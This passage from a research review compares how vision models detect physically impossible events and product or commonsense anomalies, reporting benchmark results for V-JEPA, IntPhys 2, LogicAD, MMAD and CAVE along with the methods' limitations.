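ADEPT and PLATO both start with separate objects, in line with the theory that humans have inborn or very early "core knowledge" of objects. Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, tested a model without them. V-JEPA, developed at Meta, learns by filling in missing parts of ordinary videos, such as cooking tutorials and sports clips. It predicts features of the missing part instead of its pixels. Training minimises

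$$\big\| P(E(\text{visible part})) - \bar E(\text{missing part}) \big\|_1,$$

where the encoder $E$ turns video into features, $\bar E$ is a slowly updated copy of it and $P$ makes the prediction. In the test, the model predicts the features of later frames from earlier ones, and its error serves as surprise.

V-JEPA picked the impossible video in 98% of pairs from IntPhys, a set of simple computer-generated scenes. Untrained networks stayed near 50%. A version trained on only 128 hours of unique video, repeated many times, still exceeded 70% on every property tested. V-JEPA scored lower on two other test sets, with 66% on GRASP and 62% on InfLevel. These are best-case figures, because Garrido and colleagues chose the number of past frames that worked best for each property.

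The results also depended on the kind of violation. In a separate analysis, a smaller V-JEPA clearly beat untrained networks on permanence in all three test sets, but not on solidity or collisions. Garrido and colleagues suggest that the frame rate was too low, or that such interactions were too rare in the training videos. They conclude that a model doesn't need built-in core knowledge to understand intuitive physics. Their evidence for this is stronger for permanence and continuity than for solidity.

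They also found that models that predict pixels or text did little better than untrained networks, and concluded that success depended on predicting learned features. Cosmos, a video generator that Meta researchers class as a pixel-prediction model, later scored 85% on IntPhys, which complicates that conclusion.

### IntPhys 2 and more realistic scenes

That result comes from *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025), which introduced a harder test because models had almost solved the original. The new test has 1,416 videos with realistic lighting, longer periods when objects are out of view and, in many scenes, a moving camera. The videos come in sets of four. In one set, a ball rolls down a path that is either clear or blocked by a brick, and it either continues straight or changes direction. The ball can continue straight only if there is no brick, so its motion alone doesn't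 show whether the event is possible.

| | IntPhys | IntPhys 2, main set | IntPhys 2, held-out set |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 98.3% | 53.8% | 54.7% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2% | 57.5% | 56.4% |
| Cosmos | 85.4% | 49.4% | 48.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.4% | 55.6% | 56.1% |
| GPT-4o | – | 53.8% | 53.2% |
| People | – | 96.4% | 92.4% |

Nearly all of V-JEPA's advantage disappeared. Even the small margins above 50% on the main set are overstated, because Bordes and colleagues report each model's best run out of about a dozen with different settings. On the 344 videos in the held-out set, random guessing would usually score between 45% and 55%.

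Limited memory may explain part of the failure. V-JEPA processes three or four seconds of video at a time, while the videos last about ten. If an object stays hidden too long, the model no longer has the frames that showed it. ADEPT's particles can keep a hidden object for as long as necessary, which is a practical reason to represent objects explicitly. But Bordes and colleagues tested neither ADEPT nor PLATO, and realistic scenes with a moving camera would make it harder for ADEPT to find the objects.

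These results are from 2025, and the language models in the table have had several generations of successors. A search found no IntPhys 2 scores for models released in 2026, but there is other recent evidence on vision-language models. In Smith's *Interview with William Yijiang Li* (2026), Li describes a study of whether these models can follow changes in quantity. In one video, someone spreads out a row of coins, and in a matched video someone also adds a coin. Models that correctly judged the number unchanged in the first video often failed on the second. They seemed to apply the rule that rearranging objects doesn't change their number, without tracking the coins.

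Researchers disagree about what models are missing. Garrido and colleagues consider better memory and a hierarchy of predictions, but also suggest that a model may have to handle objects itself to learn how they interact. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025), an opinion paper, also questions whether watching is enough.

### Whether detection requires explicit physics

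V-JEPA's results on IntPhys show that a model can detect some physically impossible events without explicit objects or a physics engine. It averaged 98% across the test set without training on any IntPhys videos. ADEPT scored 73% on the part that tests object permanence, even though Smith and colleagues had retrained its perception on IntPhys videos. PLATO also suggests that a physics engine is unnecessary, because it learned its dynamics from video.

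It is less clear whether a model needs to represent objects separately. The network that PLATO was compared with did badly without separate objects, but it was small and trained to reconstruct pixels from artificial scenes. V-JEPA succeeded without them, but it differs from that network in its training videos, its size and what it predicts, so we can't tell which difference made separate objects unnecessary. PLATO and ADEPT did better than chance on solidity and V-JEPA did not, but the models were tested on different videos. A fair test would run object-based and object-free models on the same IntPhys 2 scenes, with and without the true object outlines.

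### Whether explicit objects give better explanations

An object-based model has a clearer advantage in explaining a violation. ADEPT keeps a readable list of objects, much like the systems that answer questions by running symbolic programs. After a violation, the surviving particles can show that a particular object vanished or changed speed. V-JEPA's surprise score shows when something unexpected happened. Its prediction errors might also be traceable to a region of the image, but they don't identify an object or a broken rule. PLATO falls in between because it makes separate predictions for each object, but the 16 numbers that describe each object have no labels.

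A readable explanation can still identify the wrong physical rule. When a screen rotates through a yellow cube and back, ADEPT infers that the cube vanished and then returned. Smith and colleagues designed this scene to violate solidity, but ADEPT explains it as two violations of permanence because the only violations its simulation allows are changes in existence and velocity.

In the scene with the solid wall, ADEPT sometimes makes a more serious mistake. It correctly detects the object on the far side, but this is so close to the expected position that ADEPT treats the difference as measurement error. It still estimates that the object is on the near side and gives a low surprise score.

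Smith and colleagues compared the amount of surprise with people's ratings, but did not compare the explanations. In *The fine structure of surprise in intuitive physics*, adults judged how surprising a scene was, when it became surprising and why. The level of surprise was consistent across the experiments, but the explanations they implied differed in important ways. An object-based model accounted for the timing and degree of surprise, but this does not show whether it would give the same reasons as people. To test this, researchers could have a model name the object and the broken expectation, then edit the video to repair only that event. If the explanation is faithful, the surprise should disappear.

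### What an attacker could change

None of the evaluations described here includes an adversarial attack, so it is not known how well these systems would resist one. Bordes and colleagues did test models on three versions of the same scene that differed only in tiny details, such as moving clouds and video compression. Some models changed their answers, even though these differences arose by chance.

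An attacker might easily cause a false alarm. With the numbers from the ball example, if the detector missed a ball in plain view for three frames in a row, the model would assign a 99% probability to the ball having vanished. This calculation assumes that the misses are independent, but an attacker could cause all three with one sticker or pattern.

Hiding a real violation should be harder, because the attacker would have to make the detector report a ball that isn't there and keep it moving plausibly from frame to frame. An adaptive attack on ADEPT would target the perception network over the whole video and use the particle filter to check whether the false objects are believable. PLATO would have to detect objects itself before this kind of attack could be tried on it, because it is given their true outlines, which an attacker can't alter.

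## Finding and explaining anomalies in products and everyday scenes

Most faults an inspector looks for break no law of physics and are visible in a single photograph. A scratch on a juice bottle is a structural anomaly, because part of the object looks damaged. A breakfast box with two apples instead of one has a logical anomaly, because the contents break a packing rule even though both apples look perfect. Soup served with a fork and no spoon is a commonsense anomaly, because most people would find it odd even without a written rule against it.

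### Why comparing patches misses the second apple

Factories have many photographs of good products and few of faulty ones, so most detectors learn only from normal images. PatchCore, a widely used detector from 2022, stores the features of small patches from these images in a memory bank $M$. In simplified form, its score for a new image $x$ is

$$s(x) = \max_p \, \min_{m \in M} \|\phi_p(x) - m\|,$$

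where $\phi_p(x)$ holds the features of patch $p$. The score is therefore the distance between the strangest patch and the most similar normal one.

Suppose the patches of good boxes always lie within a distance of 1 from a stored patch. A scratched patch might lie at a distance of 4, which puts the box's score outside the normal range. The patches of a second apple look like the stored patches of a first apple and might lie at 0.5, so the score stays normal because the formula doesn't count apples. *Robust Logical Anomaly Detection under Capture Shifts via Synthetic Anomalies* (2026) gives the same reason for PatchCore's weakness. PatchCore models what is normal locally, while a rule about number or position covers the whole image.

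The standard test of logical anomalies is MVTec LOCO AD, which Bergmann and colleagues published in 2022. It has 3,644 images, according to *UniSLAD* (2026), and covers breakfast boxes, juice bottles, pushpins, bags of screws and splicing connectors for cables. The faults include scratches, dents and dirt (structural anomalies) and missing, extra or misplaced parts (logical anomalies). The usual measure, AUROC, is the probability that a detector scores a random faulty image higher than a random normal one, so guessing gives 50%. PatchCore reaches 89.3% on structural anomalies but 74.0% on logical ones, and only 57.8% on logical anomalies in bags of screws.

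### From a photograph to a contradiction

*LogicAD* (Jin, Feng and colleagues, 2025) expresses the packing rule in logic and uses a theorem prover to check for a contradiction. The system first has GPT-4o, a vision-language model, describe the photograph, using a prompt written for each product that lists what to examine, such as the number of slots in a connector. The model also receives enlarged regions of the picture, because it counts poorly when many similar objects appear together. It generates three descriptions, and a filter discards any that differ too much from the others.

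A language model then turns the description into logical statements. For a box with a nectarine and an apple on the left, these include `left(nectarine, 1)` and `left(apple, 1)`. In Jin and colleagues' example, a normal box has one of the two fruits but not both:

$$\big(\text{left}(\text{apple},1) \wedge \text{left}(\text{nectarine},0)\big) \vee \big(\text{left}(\text{nectarine},1) \wedge \text{left}(\text{apple},0)\big).$$

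Another rule gives each kind of fruit exactly one count. With this rule, the prover, Prover9, can rule out both permitted boxes. A box with only an apple would have zero nectarines, and a box with only a nectarine would have zero apples, but the description lists one of each. The description contradicts the rules, so the system labels the box abnormal.

The system explains the label by looking for the smallest set of statements that still causes a contradiction. Neither one apple nor one nectarine causes a contradiction by itself, so the explanation includes both statements. For a box with two apples, `left(apple, 2)` alone would be enough, because both permitted boxes have fewer apples.

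Two additions cover objects that are missing from the description or not mentioned in the rules. If the description has no tangerines, the system adds `left(tangerine, 0)`, which conflicts with a rule that requires two. Another rule allows only the listed objects on the left, so a bug on the plate also causes a contradiction.

The proof is only as reliable as the statements it starts from. If GPT-4o omits the tangerines from its description, the prover reports them missing from a normal box. If it labels the nectarine as another apple, the prover correctly flags the box but gives the wrong reason. Unlike the robot that rebuilt objects from its own descriptions, LogicAD does not compare the finished text with the image.

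Errors can also enter through the rules. The system uses a language model to decide which names mean the same or similar things, so that "mandarin" counts as "tangerine". If the model wrongly equated apples with nectarines, each permitted box would have to contain both one and zero of the same fruit. No box could satisfy that, so the prover would flag every image. The smallest explanation would then be empty, so an engineer would at least know to check the rules rather than the fruit.

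### How well logic and language detect faults

The next table shows AUROC on MVTec LOCO AD. The figures come from Jin and colleagues, except PSAD's, which *Training-Free Logical and Structural Anomaly Detection via Calibrated Fusion* (2026) reports.

| Method | What it compares | Logical | Structural |
|---|---|---|---|
| WinCLIP | Image regions and short texts | 64.3% | 64.6% |
| PatchCore | Patches | 74.0% | 89.3% |
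| GCAD | Local features and the whole image | 86.0% | 80.7% |
| ComAD | Automatically separated components | 87.7% | – |
| LogicAD | Written descriptions | 86.0% | 81.5% |
| PSAD | Parts, learned from a few labelled images | 98.1% | – |

LogicAD beats PatchCore by 12 points on logical anomalies and matches GCAD, although it uses one normal photograph and the other two use the whole training set. However, it also needs prompts and rules that a person has to prepare for each product, so the photograph isn't its only source of information about the product.

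Its 86.0% comes from a separate step that measures how much the description differs from that of a normal product, because the prover answers only yes or no and so cannot rank images. Jin and colleagues compare the prover and the text comparison on the F1 score, which combines the share of flags that are right with the share of faults found. The prover scores 83.3% and the text comparison 83.7%, so using logic barely lowers the score. But a factory that flagged products by text comparison and took its explanations from the prover would get reasons that had not determined the flag. Jin and colleagues report that the two steps rarely disagree. The simplest solution is to let the prover decide which products to flag.

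Much of the result depends on the model that writes the description. With LLaVA-1.6 in place of GPT-4o, AUROC falls to 76.2%.

PSAD, from 2024, shows that a detector can find logical anomalies without language. It divides an image into parts, so it can detect a second apple in a box from the change in composition, even though every patch looks normal. Its advantage is clearest on bags of screws, where it reaches 99.3% and LogicAD reaches 83.8%. The training-free detector from 2026 reaches 89.0% on logical anomalies overall but only 77.2% on the screws, because the parts are small, numerous and nearly identical.

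*ADClaw* (2026) combines visual comparison with a structured inspection, using pretrained models without further training. It reports the best image-level scores in its own comparison on MVTec LOCO AD. Other recent work aims to explain anomalies better. In *Interpretable Logical Anomaly Classification via Constraint Decomposition and Instruction Fine-Tuning*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) train a model to name the broken rule by answering smaller questions that a person can check. *SGDB* (2026) fits some of its limits to normal images, so fewer have to be written by hand.

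### Different lighting and deliberate attacks

On a production line, a camera may go out of focus or someone may replace a lamp. *VID-AD* (2026) introduces a dataset for testing anomaly detectors under such changes. It keeps the logical rules the same across five capture conditions, which vary the background, lighting and sharpness. A detector that reacts to a darker picture instead of a missing part should do badly on it.

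*EviRef* (2026) stores and checks each kind of evidence about normal products separately. It had the highest average AUROC of the compared methods under all five conditions, with a standard deviation of only 0.5, and needed about 20 normal images per task. This is good evidence of out-of-distribution robustness, though only for the kinds of change in the dataset.

A search found no adversarial test of inspection systems that use language. *RobustMAD* (2026) criticises the field's main benchmark for not testing robustness in depth. An adaptive attack on LogicAD would try to make GPT-4o leave the second apple out of its description. If it succeeded, the prover would find no contradiction and the faulty box would pass. Traffic-sign checkers can treat a contradiction as a sign of tampering, but that method would miss this attack.

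### Multimodal models as factory inspectors

The main benchmark, *MMAD* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2024), tests whether general multimodal models could work as quality inspectors. It has 39,672 multiple-choice questions about 8,366 images from four datasets, including MVTec LOCO AD, and covers 38 kinds of product and 244 kinds of defect. GPT-4V wrote the questions from images with the defects marked in red, and 26 people spent more than 200 hours removing bad questions.

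The seven tasks range from deciding whether a product is faulty to analysing how a defect might affect it. The human scores come from three researchers in the field and five other people, who answered a sample of 177 questions. These scores are rough estimates because the sample has about 25 questions per task.

| | Is it faulty? | Which defect? | Average of seven tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 95.2% | 75.0% | 86.7% |
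| Other people | 86.9% | 66.3% | 78.7% |
| GPT-4o | 68.6% | 65.8% | 74.9% |
| GPT-5-mini | 64.1% | 67.4% | 77.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 65.0% | 62.6% | 76.1% |
| InspectorGPT | 73.9% | – | 82.4% |
| Guessing | 50.0% | 25.0% | 28.6% |

The figures for GPT-5-mini and Qwen3.5-9B come from *ADClaw*. *InspectorGPT* (2026) introduces a model trained for inspection, and its average is almost the same as the 82.3% reported in *AD-Copilot* (2026). Both averages are higher than the non-experts', but they are a poor measure of fault finding because they also include questions about what the product is, on which GPT-4o already did better than the experts in 2024. InspectorGPT is still 13 points behind the non-experts at deciding whether a product is faulty.

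*Global Logic and Local Search* (2026) reports better results on two parts of MMAD. Gemini 3 correctly judged 85.7% of products in the MVTec part and 76.4% in the VisA part, which has more complex objects. The paper's own method, built on the much smaller Qwen3-VL, reached 96.5% and 88.2% when it could compare each product with a normal one. The low scores in the table are therefore not a fixed limit of such models, but these results do not show that the method would match experts on all of MMAD.

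Knowing more about defects doesn't necessarily help a model find them. Jiang and colleagues gave InternVL2-76B, an open model, written descriptions of each product's normal state and possible faults. Its accuracy at naming the defect rose from 54.2% to 71.0%, but its accuracy at deciding whether there was one fell from 68.3% to 66.7%. *InspectorGPT* describes a similar trade-off in two models trained to reason about defects. One of them, JUDO, scored 20 points higher than its base model at describing defects but six points lower at telling faulty products from good ones.

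Jiang and colleagues drew boxes around the regions that PatchCore, a specialist detector, had flagged, to help a smaller InternVL2 model decide whether a product was faulty. Accuracy fell from 63.8% to 54.3%, because PatchCore also flags regions on good products and the model treated the boxes as evidence of a fault. Boxes around the true defects raised accuracy to 73.9%. A specialist detector can therefore help a language model only if it reliably leaves good products unmarked.

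### Everyday scenes that offend common sense

Some everyday anomalies, such as a fork beside a bowl of soup, violate common sense rather than a factory rule. *CAVE: Detecting and Explaining Commonsense Anomalies in Visual Environments* (Bhagwatkar, Montariol and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark of real photographs and screenshots collected from Reddit. The benchmark, which is unrelated to the CAVE classifier, contains 361 images, of which 309 show a total of 334 anomalies and 52 are normal. Five crowdworkers examined each image, and trained annotators combined their answers.

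A model has to describe what is wrong, explain why it is abnormal and suggest how it might have happened. The benchmark calls the last task justification. The table gives F1 scores for finding and describing anomalies, and accuracy for explaining them.

| Model | Finding, plain prompt | Finding, best prompt | Explaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 51.2% | 56.6% | 88.0% |
| o1 | 46.0% | 52.8% | 91.0% |
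| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 43.3% | 51.3% | 80.5% |
| LLaVA-OneVision 72B | 27.3% | 43.2% | 85.2% |

Models explain anomalies much better than they find them, but explaining is easier because the model is first given a correct description of the anomaly. When objects were missing, for example, models found only 28% of the anomalies but correctly explained 95% once told about them. Anyone who reads that soup came with a fork and no spoon can say what is wrong without seeing the picture. Testing the models on the descriptions alone would show how much the image adds.

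The 57% score for finding anomalies has no direct human comparison, although people supplied the reference answers and rated most of the anomalies easy to spot. Three annotators compared GPT-4o's justifications with human ones for 100 anomalies. On average, they judged fewer than seven of GPT-4o's justifications to be better on any of the three criteria, although many were similar in quality when GPT-4o had found the anomaly itself.

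These scores are for an earlier generation of models, all from 2024. A search found no CAVE results for models released in 2026.

Newer tests do not fill the gap, partly because many use generated pictures. GPT-4o scored 85.3% on WHOOPS, an older set of generated scenes, compared with 51.2% on CAVE. Generated scenes tend to be uncluttered, with one obvious oddity. *LADBench* (2026) has more than 1,000 generated images with logical faults, but its 100 normal images are real phone photographs, many of them landscapes. A model could separate the two groups by detecting which pictures look generated, without using common sense.

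False alarms were also common on CAVE's real scenes. With the plain prompt, GPT-4o found half of the 334 anomalies, about 167, and raised about 150 false alarms, so 52.4% of its reports were correct. In one photograph it reported a missing chair although every place at the table had one. Bhagwatkar and colleagues examined 86 false alarms by hand and attributed 44% to perception errors, 49% to reasoning errors and the rest to both. Some of the false alarms they didn't examine may have been real anomalies that the annotators missed.

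### When the flag is right and the reason is wrong

CAVE gives a rough estimate of how often models correctly flag an anomaly but give the wrong reason. GPT-4o wrongly explained 9.1% of the anomalies it had found itself, and o1 7.0%, even though the models had received the correct description before explaining.

GPT-4o also judged the explanations. It agreed with people in 89% of the cases the researchers checked, so its error rate is about as high as the rate it was measuring. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, as a second judge of the descriptions, scored GPT-4o slightly higher than GPT-4o scored itself. This makes favouritism unlikely but doesn't make the estimate for explanations more precise.

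The models are worse at locating anomalies than at describing them. When Bhagwatkar and colleagues asked GPT-4o to draw a box around an anomaly they had already described to it, only 21.7% of the boxes overlapped the true box by at least 10%, measured as the shared area divided by the total area the two boxes cover.

*IAD-R1* (2025) shows a case in which Claude Sonnet 4 gave the right answer about an industrial image after flawed reasoning. *SPD-Faith Bench* (2026) documents the same fault in comparisons of ordinary pictures, where a model noticed a difference but described a change of colour as a change of position. These examples don't show how common the fault is.

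*AnomalyJev* (2026) evaluates 11 vision-language models on the same images. It breaks each explanation into separate claims, such as what the defect is and where it is, and checks them against the known defect. Its automatic judge was trained on explanations from three of the 11 models, which could affect how it rates those three compared with the others.

Even a perfect judge of this kind could not show that an explanation is faithful. A model might flag the box because the photograph was unusually dark, then correctly report a second apple. *Deciding Without Pointing* (2026) calls agreement with the known defect plausibility, and distinguishes it from faithfulness. To test what a decision depends on, it covers regions of an image with matching blocks from normal images of the same product. If replacing the second apple with the normal contents of the box doesn't change the decision, the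 decision did not depend on the apple.

*A Structured Benchmark for Text-Guided Anomaly Detection* (2026) tests how well models inspect only a named part of a product, and concludes that standard benchmarks overstate how well text instructions control a model's decision. An inspector who asks about a bottle's cap may therefore receive a verdict based on its label.

### A plan for explaining the cause of a defect

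Engineers usually want to know what caused a defect as well as what it is. Penn State's *Researchers building manufacturing AI that can explain reasoning to engineers*, from November 2026, announces a project to identify defects and suggest their causes. The US Department of Energy funds the project through its Genesis Mission, a programme for AI in science. Neural networks will look for cracks, pores and other defects in photographs of welds at a Pennsylvania manufacturer. A knowledge graph, which stores expert knowledge as linked facts, will connect each defect with possible causes. If the system finds pores, for example, it might suggest that the welder moved the electrode too fast, and a person would decide whether to change the speed. A second case study, with General Motors, concerns how to redistribute work along an assembly line.

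The project has not published results. Its explanations will be unusually easy to test, because a welder can follow the advice and see whether the pores disappear.
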